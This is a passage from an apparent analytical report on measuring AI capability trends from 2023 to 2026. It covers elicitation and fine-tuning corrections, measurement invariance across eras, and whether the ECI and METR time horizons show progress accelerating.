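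If elicitation behaves the same way, nobody can multiply the 9 from PaLM by the 20 from Toolformer and credit a 2026 model with a gain of 180. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which also studies training methods, adds that its estimates can't account for differences in training data, and that developers often don't publish how they trained their models. Without that information, or a family of models trained at several sizes, the third step of the calculation is guesswork. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore useful for describing how much early elicitation techniques mattered, but poor for correcting a trend that runs to 2026.

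### Preparing every model equally

A model can also be better prepared for a test because its developer trained it on similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this *training on the test task*. They distinguish it from training on the test questions themselves and regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. They correct for it by giving every model the same extra training on such tasks before the test.

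They fine-tuned their 56 base models on about 100,000 multiple-choice examples before testing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics examples before testing them on GSM8K. To measure the newer models' advantage, they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = a × max(0, log F − f) + θN + r

A is accuracy, F is training compute, f is the point where scores start to rise above chance, a is how fast they then rise, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal training compute.

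| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned copies of older models over the originals | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last two rows check the method. The researchers created an advantage by fine-tuning copies of the older models, then nearly eliminated it by fine-tuning both groups. This supports their view that practice on similar tasks explains most of the newer models' lead.

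The result concerns models with equal training compute, so it doesn't show that AI stopped improving in 2023. Models trained with more compute still scored higher after fine-tuning, but the extra gain per unit of compute nearly disappeared. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also compared the best scores at each level of compute before and after the cutoff. Fine-tuning shrank the improvement between the two periods about sixfold on MMLU and fivefold on GSM8K.

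In this study, older models gained most from extra elicitation, whereas in the AISI-led study newer models gained more from larger budgets. Fine-tuning supplies what older models lack, but a larger budget helps newer models more because they can already make use of it. Researchers therefore can't predict which way a correction will move the trend without knowing which part of the setup differed.

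The main objection to equal preparation is that it removes some of what people want to measure. Someone who uses a model as released benefits from the training its developer gave it. If a 2026 model is better at fixing software because its developer trained it on thousands of software tasks, most users would call that progress.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) largely accept this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They say the method measures a model's "potential" and should complement ordinary testing, not replace it. As evidence that potential is worth measuring, they ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings from each pair of benchmarks using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Equal fine-tuning raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76.

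Zhang and colleagues found that base models that were better at predicting ordinary text before any fine-tuning tended to rank higher after it, with an average tau of 0.78. This suggests that the method reveals something already in the model, and that the benchmarks don't agree merely because fine-tuning makes them all test how well a model responds to fine-tuning.

The choice of practice material can still affect the score. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. The paper's alternative needs only one solved example. The model practices on that example, then on the test questions without their answers, and training rewards it for giving the same answer as the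 majority of its own attempts.

With this method, the choice of example changed the result by less than a point. When Wang and Heckel let models practice on half the test questions, the models did almost equally well on the other half, which suggests that they weren't just memorizing answers. Before the practice, models that developers had fine-tuned for mathematics led their 7-billion-parameter base model by an average of 27 points. Practice removed most of that lead, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, kept an advantage.

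Cost and access limit all these versions. Zhang and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters, many benchmarks have no training data, and some companies make it hard to fine-tune their models. Outsiders can't apply the method to most of the leading models since 2023.

### Choosing a correction

The right correction depends on the target quantity and on whether the old model still runs:

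| Target quantity | Old model available | Old model gone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-setup score | Run both models in a common setup, at several budgets if possible | Run the new model in the old setup |
| Best score of its day | Try more of the setups known at the time | Use the best published score as a lower bound |
| Updated score | Run the old model with current elicitation | Estimate it from scaffold and budget effects, with a wide range |
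| Ceiling | Use the best result from large budgets, several scaffolds and fine-tuning as a lower bound | Use the best published score as a weaker lower bound |

Preparing all the models equally gives a fixed-setup score, with the fine-tuning counted as part of the setup. The compute-equivalent gain does not estimate any of the four quantities, because it only converts the difference between two known scores into another unit.

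For most comparisons between 2023 and 2026, the best option is to re-run the old models that are still available, in both their original setups and current ones, and use the results to estimate scaffold effects for the retired models. The additive equation is too uncertain to support a single corrected score for a retired model. A researcher can instead calculate the trend twice, first assuming that the old model would have gained nothing from the new setup, then assuming that it would have gained as much as the new model did. In the invented example, this gives the old model a score between 20% and 47%, a range that includes the true 35%. The range can still miss the true score if the old model gains more than the new one, as happened with fine-tuning.

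### The minimum record

A later researcher can apply these corrections only if the original testers recorded enough detail. The format that *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes for the OpenEval archive includes some of these details, such as the tools a model could use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* asks anyone testing one part of an agent to list every fixed setting, report how often the agent used that part on each task, and keep the paired results.

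Corrections for effort need a little more:

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and test date | Running the same model again |
| Full prompts, tool definitions and scaffold code | Running other models in the same setup, and estimating scaffold effects |
| Limits on tokens, time and money, with actual use on each task and current prices | Cost curves and a budget term |
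| Number of attempts, any feedback on correctness, and how the final answer was chosen | Matching the rules for retries |
| Result of every attempt at every task, with the tools used | Linking tests and checking whether a tool mattered |
| Fine-tuning data and method, and training compute if known | Equal preparation and compute-equivalent gains |
| Setups tried and rejected, practice scores after each change, and staff time | Judging whether testers tried equally hard |

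Testers already have most of this in their files when they finish. They are most likely to lose the practice scores in the last row, because failed prompts and abandoned scaffolds seldom seem worth saving. But those scores show whether performance had leveled off or was still climbing when the testers stopped, which nobody can reconstruct from the final result.

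## Whether a test measures the same thing in every era

Testers could give an old and a new model the same tasks in the same setup and still misjudge the difference, because the same gain in average score can come from different kinds of improvement. In this invented example, a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2 logits:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
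|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| New model A | 92% | 62% | 18% | 58% |
| New model B | 88% | 50% | 35% | 58% |

Model A is half a logit better than the old model on every task. Model B is better only on the hard tasks, by 1.4 logits. On a chart of success against difficulty, A's curve is the old curve moved to the right, while B's matches the old curve except on the hard tasks, where it is higher. A and B have the same average score, but if next year's test has only hard tasks, A will score 18% and B 35%.

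*Measurement invariance* is the condition that excludes cases like B. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead*, quote a definition from 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test result, ξ is the true ability, g is the group the test-taker belongs to, and F is the distribution of results. Among test-takers of equal ability, results must follow the same distribution in every group. If the groups are eras, a 2023 model and a 2026 model of equal ability must have the same chance of success on each task. Newer models can still do better on every task, as long as their higher ability accounts for the difference. If ability doesn't account for the difference on a task, that task shows *differential item functioning* (DIF).

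Metric invariance, one weaker condition, requires only that each task respond equally strongly to ability in both groups. That isn't enough for comparisons across years. If training on similar problems made every task one logit easier for newer models, metric invariance could still hold, but the newer models would appear to have gained a logit of ability.

DIF can be large on well-known AI benchmarks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared questions in English with the same questions in other languages. On MGSM, a multilingual set of mathematics problems, 48% of the questions showed significant DIF, and the average shift in difficulty was 1.14 logits. On MMLU, 32% did, and the average shift was 1.50 logits. Translation can change the question, so these figures are weak evidence of how much DIF to expect between eras. Still, a shift of 1.14 logits would equal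 more than seven months of progress at 0.15 logits a month.

### Harder tasks catching up

On METR's tasks, progress seems to have moved toward longer ones. Meng and colleagues divided the models in the TH1 data at September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, and measured how fast success rates rose before and after. They then fitted a Rasch model, in which each AI model has one ability and each task a fixed difficulty, and calculated the rises it predicts for the later period. All figures are in percentage points a year:

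| Human time | Before | After | After, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | About 0 | 2.0 |
| 1–4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4–15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15–60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1–4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

In the observed data, the fastest progress moved from tasks of 1–4 minutes to tasks of 15–60 minutes. The Rasch model predicts the same peak, so the shift doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the kind of progress AI is making.

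This happens because the success rate follows an S-curve as ability grows. If ability grows by one logit a year, the success rate rises by about 2 points a year on tasks that models solve 2% of the time, 25 points on those they solve half the time, and 5 points on those they solve 95% of the time. So even when ability grows steadily, the success rate on each group of tasks rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and the fast rise comes later for harder groups.

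Meng and colleagues conclude that one rising ability explains most of the shift. It does explain why the peak moved, but the predicted rises account for only a little over half of the variation in the observed rises across the six groups. From the 1–4 minute group upward, the observed rise minus the predicted rise is −14, −7, −2, +1 and +8 points a year. Random errors probably wouldn't increase so steadily with task length. Scores on longer tasks seem to have risen somewhat more than one ability can explain, and scores on shorter tasks somewhat less.

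### New models in new scaffolds

Better scaffolds could produce the same pattern, since a scaffold that keeps a model on track for hours helps little on a one-minute task. Separating the two explanations requires runs that pair models from one era with scaffolds from the other, and the METR data include almost none. For tasks over four hours, only one scaffold was used with models from both periods, and only one of those models was released after September 2024, and it isn't a reasoning model.

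The era of the model and the era of the scaffold are *collinear*, meaning they change together. SWE-bench Verified has the same problem, and it also has few very hard tasks. Meng and colleagues estimate an extra gain on the hardest tasks of 9 points a year in METR's data and 2.3 points a year in SWE-bench's. The SWE-bench estimate isn't statistically significant, and neither gain can be attributed to the models alone.

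METR's re-runs in new software help only a little, because the oldest model it compared, GPT-4o, has a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes. GPT-4o will fail nearly all four-hour tasks in both the old and the new software, so its results can't show how much a better scaffold helps on them.

### A test without a scaffold

Meng and colleagues used results from LiveCodeBench, the set of programming problems that models solve without tools. The results cover 66 models, 14 of them from before September 2024, and 1,055 problems from two contest sites. Of these problems, 322 are labeled easy, 383 medium and 350 hard, and the labels don't depend on any model's results. Overall success rates were 83% on easy problems, 45% on medium and 18% on hard.

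CurveShift estimates each model's ability from the easy and medium tasks and then holds that estimate fixed. A Rasch fit to all of model B's results gives it the same ability as A, half a logit above the old model, because A and B have the same total score. B's extra gain on hard tasks then appears to be 0.9 logits. CurveShift instead gives B no improvement on the easy and medium tasks and the full 1.4-logit gain on the hard ones.

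With ability frozen, they fit this equation to the hard problems:

log-odds of success = α × ability + cᵢ + δ × post

The term cᵢ accounts for the difficulty of problem i, and post is 1 for models released from September 2024 onward and 0 for earlier ones. The quantity of interest is δ, the newer models' extra gain on hard problems. The term α is the discrimination of hard problems compared with the others. The researchers *pin* α, meaning they choose its value instead of estimating it.

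They do this because α and δ can explain the same results. Suppose newer models are 2 logits more able on average. They lead by 2.4 logits on the hard problems if α is 1 and δ is 0.4, but also if α is 1.2 and δ is 0. When the researchers tried to estimate both, the sign of δ depended on where the computer started its search.

With α fixed at 1, δ is 0.40 logits, enough to raise the success rate on hard problems from 18% to 25%. The uncorrected value was 0.45, and the method found an effect of about 0.08 even in simulations with no real effect. δ rises to 0.74 logits at α = 0.83 and 1.35 at α = 0.55. It falls to zero only when α reaches about 1.22.

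Meng and colleagues call α = 1 the conservative choice because they estimate α at 0.83. But in their simulation, the estimator also returned 0.83 when the true value was 1. If it's equally biased on the real data, 1 is the best guess rather than a conservative one, and the margin before the effect disappears is smaller than it sounds.

### How solid the 0.40 is

To get intervals, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the data and refitted everything. They sampled whole groups at a time, since results for the same problem or the same model aren't independent:

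| Unit sampled | Number of units | 95% interval for δ, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1,055 | 0.16 to 0.67 |
| Contests | About 100 | 0.11 to 0.70 |
| Models | 66 | 0.09 to 0.60 |
| Model families | 11 | −0.25 to 0.73 (uncorrected) |

The first three intervals exclude zero, so the effect probably isn't an accident of which problems or models are in the data. The last interval leaves it unclear whether the effect would appear in a developer's models that aren't in the data. Eleven families are too few for this method to work well, and a version designed for small numbers of families gave a p-value of about 0.085.

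Much of the effect comes from OpenAI's models, which make up 18 of the 66. Leaving them out cuts the uncorrected estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, while leaving out any other family gives between 0.44 and 0.55. Meng and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the changed mix of developers. When they compare old and new models within each of the four families that have both, they get 0.52 logits (0.21 to 0.76), but only 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.51) without OpenAI. The evidence for a change in shape is therefore fairly good for OpenAI's models but weak for other developers' models.

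Most of the other checks changed the size of the effect but not its direction:

- It was 0.79 logits on problems from Codeforces and 0.30 on those from AtCoder, the other contest site.
- On problems published after a model's release, which the model can't have memorized, it was 0.67.
- Without the Rasch formula, comparing older and newer models with similar scores on the easy and medium problems gave 0.61. Only the weaker newer models had older counterparts to match.

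The main analysis gives more weight to the older models' results, most of which come from ten attempts instead of one. In a check that used equal weights, the effect vanished, with δ falling to about −0.05. Meng and colleagues reject this result because equal weights also gave −0.09 in simulations where the true effect was 0.45. Their argument is convincing, but they also say they tried many specifications before settling on the design, which is a reason to want a replication.

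The effect seems to grow gradually rather than change suddenly at the dividing date. Moving that date from May 2024 to January 2025 steadily raises the uncorrected effect from 0.20 to 0.67, and in a version of the analysis with no dividing date, the effect grows by about one logit a year.

Even without a scaffold, the setups differ, because newer models often generate much longer reasoning before they answer, and δ includes whatever they gain from that. Giving the older models ten attempts wouldn't have closed the gap. They solved 3.8% of the hard problems per attempt and 7.0% within ten, while newer models solved 27.6% in one. But these data don't show how the older models would have done with longer reasoning, or how much of δ comes from reasoning training and how much from larger models.

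### Why nobody can repeat the experiment

Repeating the test on another subject requires results for individual problems, difficulty ratings that don't come from models, no scaffold, and enough models from before and after September 2024. Few public benchmarks meet all four conditions. Meng and colleagues tried MathArena, which collects models' results on mathematics contests. Each of its five 2025 contests had results for between 35 and 67 models, but at most two of those models were from before September 2024, because testers mostly ran the models that were current at the time.

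A new mathematics benchmark written today couldn't be run on many of the leading models of 2023 and early 2024, because they are no longer available. The older models with downloadable weights are too few for a good test, and they don't include the OpenAI models that account for most of the effect. The finding will probably remain limited to competitive programming, because nobody can check whether older models would have shown the same pattern in law or biology.

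### One ability or several

B differs from A on hard tasks, but models can also differ in which subjects they do well on. The ECI assumes that a single number can describe each model's capability, and Epoch AI kept that assumption when it adopted a Bayesian fit. Ho and colleagues say the assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. It may still be close enough to the truth, depending on how much the single number leaves out.

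Benchmarks mostly agree on how to rank models. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a coding test predicts a mathematics ranking almost as well as another mathematics test does.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, which differ on almost any task. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that benchmarks covering many years will show higher correlations for this reason. Height and vocabulary are likewise strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age, though neither depends much on the other. A high correlation across years therefore can't establish that models have one underlying ability.

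Ho and colleagues also checked how well their fit predicts scores on individual benchmarks. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, 0.81 for those with more than 40, and about 0.86 for all scores together. The overall figure is probably higher partly because it also reflects how well the fit captures differences in difficulty between benchmarks. The errors have a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models work with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

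### "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for such patterns with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the best sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance and gave positive weights to all the main benchmarks, so it looks like general capability.

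The second component gave its largest positive weights to tests where a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on it were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham named it "Claudiness". It was barely larger than the second component in random data of the same shape, and the later components were no larger than noise. Burnham filled in the many missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

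Burnham considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, skills are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all. The scores look nearly the same in both worlds. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The difference matters to forecasters because in a contingent world a single scale works only as long as developers keep improving every skill together.

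A developer's relative strengths and weaknesses can also change. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Claude's advantage in software has lasted through most generations, but its weakness in mathematics may be shrinking. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had mathematics scores within one ECI point of their general scores, while earlier models had larger gaps.

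These subject scores can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in general. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every subject to match the general index. A mathematics score of 160 means a model does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. If all models improved twice as fast in mathematics as in everything else, the scaling would remove the difference.

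### People on the same scale

A single scale fails more clearly when people take the tests too. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the Rosetta Stone data as if they were AI models. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked as more capable than experts with PhDs.

This happened because the scale measures how hard tasks are for AI. Average people had mostly taken tests of common sense and vision, such as a visual physics test on which three volunteers scored 100%. Experts had mostly taken science exams such as GPQA Diamond, on which highly skilled people from other fields score only 22%. Many models do better on GPQA Diamond than on the visual test, so the fit counted average people's results as more impressive than experts' results.

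Missing data also contributed to the misranking, since average people had no scores on the hard exams. When the lab filled the gaps with estimated scores, most expert groups moved back above average people, though average people still ranked higher than they should. Removing eight benchmarks that are easy for people put the groups in a sensible order, with average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54 and domain experts at 2.54. It also narrowed the scale, leaving it mostly technical and scientific.

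The lab's later four-axis version of the index keeps all the benchmarks and gives each test-taker four abilities:

expected score = c + (1 − c)σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The θs are the abilities, the a's are how much a benchmark depends on each, d is the benchmark's difficulty and c is the score from guessing. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The lab named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. It puts the leading models of August 2026 level with skilled generalists on agentic capabilities and above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning.

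Four axes predict left-out scores much better than one, raising their total log-probability by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33. That's strong evidence against a single scale for people and models together, but weaker evidence about models alone. The comparison included the human groups and the benchmarks that are easy for people, where the single scale was already known to fail.

The extra axes also required extra assumptions. Most of the table is empty, and without these assumptions the fit settled on two different sets of axes. The lab assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last, by more after a longer gap. The gain of about 1,000 is for the version with these assumptions, which did about 107 better than four axes without them. But the assumption about new releases builds some progress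 into the estimates, so where scores are scarce, a trend drawn through the estimates partly reflects that assumption. The original Rosetta Stone fit avoids this by ignoring release dates.

The legacy question-answering axis may partly reflect the era a model comes from. The eight benchmarks that depend most purely on this axis were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so recent models' positions on it come from the assumptions rather than results. The lab leaves this axis out of its forecasts.

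### Good fit is weak evidence of invariance

The correlations between benchmarks and the R² values suggest that a single scale is good enough for ranking models in most cases. Measuring progress across years is more demanding, and a good fit offers little reassurance for this purpose because it can absorb the change researchers are looking for.

Meng and colleagues showed this with simulated data in which newer models gained an extra 0.5 logits on hard problems. They fitted a two-parameter model with no term for era, and only 0.016 logits of the extra gain appeared in the residuals. The fit accounted for the rest by estimating newer models as more able and hard problems as easier and more discriminating. A high R² for the ECI could hide a similar change, so it doesn't prove that tasks worked the same way in 2023 and 2026.

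### Bias and noise

A failure of invariance biases a trend when its size is related to the release date. Otherwise it mostly adds noise. Suppose each task is easier or harder for newer models than their ability predicts, by a random amount with a standard deviation of one logit. With 100 independent tasks, these errors average out to about 0.1 logits, or three weeks of progress, and more tasks would reduce this further.

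Adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. If developers train each generation of models more heavily on the kinds of task in the benchmark, scores might rise by an extra 0.3 logits a year without any improvement in other work. A true trend of 1.8 logits a year would then look like 2.1. One remedy is to fine-tune all the models equally before testing them, where this is possible. Leaked answers and improving scaffolds also inflate the trend if newer models benefit more from them.

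A developer's specialty is harder to classify. Suppose Claude models always score higher on software than their general ability predicts, and by a constant amount. That advantage cancels when two Claude models are compared, but in a trend that tracks the best model at each date, it cancels only while the same developer leads. When the lead passes from OpenAI to Anthropic, an index with many software tests rises by part of that advantage on top of any gain in general ability, and an index with many mathematics tests may understate that gain.

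Extra gains on hard tasks bias a trend when the tests change. In CurveShift, the way δ falls as α rises implies that newer models lead older ones by about 2 logits on easy and medium problems. The lead is 0.40 logits larger on hard problems, an increase of about a fifth. Both leads are real, but benchmark creators keep replacing easy tests with hard ones, so an index that links the tests can shift from the smaller lead toward the larger one and show a speedup that came from the choice of tasks.

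Differences between people and models do not affect a trend that includes only models. But the estimated date when AI matches experts depends on which tasks the experts took, so these differences can shift that date by years.

Researchers can check for the harmful kind of failure by fitting the trend separately to different groups of tasks, as Meng and colleagues recommend for difficulty. The comparison has to use logits, because percentages give different slopes even when a single ability is rising, and it has to keep a common unit, which the ECI's subject scores don't. If the slopes agree, one scale can measure the speed of progress even when it predicts some benchmarks badly. If they don't, researchers need to report a separate rate for each group, because any overall rate would depend on how many tasks of each kind the test included.

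## How the method changes the trend

When two slopes are compared, the choice of unit alone can make steady progress appear to accelerate. The choice of tests, releases and curve can then change how large the acceleration looks, when it seems to begin and which developers it applies to.

### The same predictions on two scales

Suppose the best models of four successive years have abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 logits. A researcher can relabel every ability C as A = e^C and every difficulty D as B = e^D. The Rasch formula σ(C − D) then becomes

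P = A / (A + B)

and gives the same answer for every model and task:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability in logits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Relabelled ability | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 | 54.6 |
| Chance of solving a task of difficulty 3 logits | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

The models gain 1 logit every year. On the new scale, they gain 4.7, then 12.7, then 34.5. Taking logarithms of the original abilities instead gives abilities of 0, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.4, so progress seems to slow down. No test result can favor one of these scales over another, because they all give the same predictions.

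The claim "AI progress is speeding up" is incomplete without a unit of measurement. Data can support or refute more specific claims, such as "the log-odds of success on a given task rose faster in 2025 than in 2023" or "time horizons now double in fewer months". Some claims need no unit, such as claims about which of two models is stronger or when a model first solved half of a particular set of tasks.

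A smooth relabelling of the scale doesn't change the ratio of the slopes just before and just after a sudden change of pace, but it can change the ratio of gains over longer periods. Suppose ability rises from 0.5 to 1 logit in one year and from 1 to 2 in the next, with the pace doubling at the start of the second year. The slope doubles at that moment on any smooth scale, because relabelling stretches the scale equally just before and just after it. The second year's gain is twice the first year's in logits, 4.4 times as large on the exponential scale and the same on the logarithmic one. Developers release too few models for anyone to measure a slope right next to a break, so published ratios average over months or years and depend on the scale.

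### Is any scale the right one?

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. A score is an imperfect measure of some trait, and that trait is an imperfect stand-in for what people care about. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we wouldn't conclude that they are 50% better.

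The S-shaped curve determines how much a gain in benchmark score counts on the ECI. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability, and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. Another curve would space the models differently, and the cut-off straight line that Ho and colleagues tried fitted their data about as well. According to the essay, this is a minor problem for the overall picture, since a model's ECI correlates at about 0.97 with its rank. The essay's greater concern is the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its position and slope. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve of any shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

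Time horizons have a natural unit, but treating minutes as capability leads to odd results. The essay gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. The step between these consecutive releases is more minutes than the distance from zero to Opus 4.5, yet it is only 1.3 doublings. The essay suggests that the exponential growth comes from people rather than from AI, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. This fits METR's finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same issues, since few people would call the maintainers 18 times better at programming.

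Epoch AI has more confidence in its scale. It regards the ECI as linear. It says the slope of a trend means nothing by itself, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. It adds that other quantities may not rise linearly with ECI points. When the index came out, for example, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 15 points a year would multiply time horizons by eight each year. A straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential curve on METR's can therefore represent the same progress.

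Epoch's rule about slopes works as long as "progress" means rising log-odds of success on benchmark tasks. The further claim that equal ECI gains are equally impressive is a convention, and the essay is right that no amount of benchmark data could establish it. Forecasters can still choose between scales by checking which one better predicts the results of later models. A straight line on one scale is a curve on another, so extending a straight line on each gives different forecasts.

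### Tests for a change of pace

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of slope on their capability scale and found one in spring 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Under their conversion formula, that would cut the doubling time for time horizons from 6.4 months to 3.3.

On simulated data, the test had an average false-positive rate of 38%, meaning it often reported an acceleration that wasn't there. Even if the test never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would be only 2.6 times as likely when there was an acceleration as when there wasn't (1 divided by 0.38). Someone who initially put the chance of an acceleration at 50% should end up no more than 72% sure. The test is weak evidence by itself, although the near-doubling it found is a large change.

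In April 2026, Epoch AI used a stricter method, comparing eight curves by how well they predicted results that had not been used to fit them. Epoch first fitted each curve to the early data and used it to predict the following six months. It then added one more observation, fitted the curve again and repeated the process. A very flexible curve can match every bump in the past data, but this usually makes its forecasts worse, so the method does not unfairly favor flexible curves.

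One of the eight curves was a straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, and a third allowed a single break at any date. The other five bent upward smoothly. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

Epoch applied them to four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- a mathematics index, which Epoch built from results on individual questions
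- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems

Progress had sped up on the first three measures. The pair of lines, which has a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by growth two to three times as fast, gave the best forecasts across them. Several of the smooth curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. The choice still affects forecasts, because the pair of lines implies steady growth at a new, faster pace, while the smooth curves imply that the pace is still rising.

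The term "reasoning model" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Developers did more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and models began to write out long reasoning and use much larger inference budgets. A comparison at a fixed budget would exclude some of the gain from those larger budgets.

On WeirdML, the single straight line made the best forecasts. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and the forecasts begin in January 2025, after o1 came out. This left little opportunity to fit the curves to the earlier pace, so the comparison could easily have missed a real change. WeirdML is therefore weak evidence against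 an acceleration. But the other three measures don't show that one happened in every field, since they mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers automatically.

### Which releases count

A trend also depends on which models are in it. Epoch repeated its tests with four selections:

| Selection | Possible effect on the trend |
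|---|---|
| Only models that set a new record | Lucky scores are more likely to count, and periods with many releases get more weight |
| Main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Minor variants no longer add points, but someone has to decide what is minor |
| The best score available on each day | A long gap between releases looks like a stall followed by a jump |
| The same, with a straight line drawn between records | Frequent releases no longer look like faster progress |

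Its main conclusions were the same for all four, so a change in how often companies release models is unlikely to have caused the 2024 acceleration.

All four still combine several developers, which can make the trend accelerate even when no developer has sped up. Suppose developer A starts at 130 points and gains 10 a year, while B starts at 120 and gains 20 a year. B takes the lead after one year, and the best available score then rises by 20 points a year instead of 10.

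The actual trend seems to mix faster progress by individual developers with changes in which developer leads. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), nostalgebraist split the ECI trend by developer. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, which let the company overtake its rivals and set the pace for the whole frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but they sped up by a similar factor in late 2025 and then took the lead. The data for each company are sparse, but on this reading neither has sped up twice, so it would be a mistake to multiply the two changes and infer a fourfold acceleration.

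### Do the ECI and time horizons confirm each other?

Growth in time horizons sped up at about the same date as growth in the ECI. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, which roughly doubles the slope on a logarithmic chart. The two measures may share some errors, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

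The y-axis essay suggests that the choice of tasks may affect the trend. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. In the ECI fit, the new benchmarks' average discrimination is about 1.5 times that of older ones. If the index now depends more on the skills that new models are best at, the fit would count some of that specialization as general ability.

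METR's suite has a similar divide. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are single software actions that take people seconds, and most of the rest are much longer. The trend steepens at about the point where models solve 25% of the suite, which is where they move from the short tasks to the longer ones. Longer tasks may separate models more sharply because every step has to succeed. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 97%, its log-odds of success on a single step rise by 0.5. On a task of 50 such steps, its success rate rises from 8% to 22%, and its log-odds rise by 1.2. Steady improvement on single steps would then look like an acceleration once models reached the long tasks.

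This would also explain why Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR removed the model's failures on short tasks from its data. Without them, the fitted curve could follow the sharper pattern of the long tasks. WeirdML is consistent with this explanation too, since it is a single benchmark with low discrimination and shows no bend. The essay describes its evidence as far from conclusive.

A scale stretched above some level of ability should bend every developer's trend at that level. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on the ECI in June 2024, slightly above GPT-4o's 127, and nostalgebraist finds no bend for Anthropic that year. An index tilted toward reasoning models could explain the difference, since Anthropic had no reasoning model yet. But Anthropic released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and its trend seems to have bent only late that year. The artefact may explain some of the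 2024 acceleration, but it doesn't easily explain all of it.

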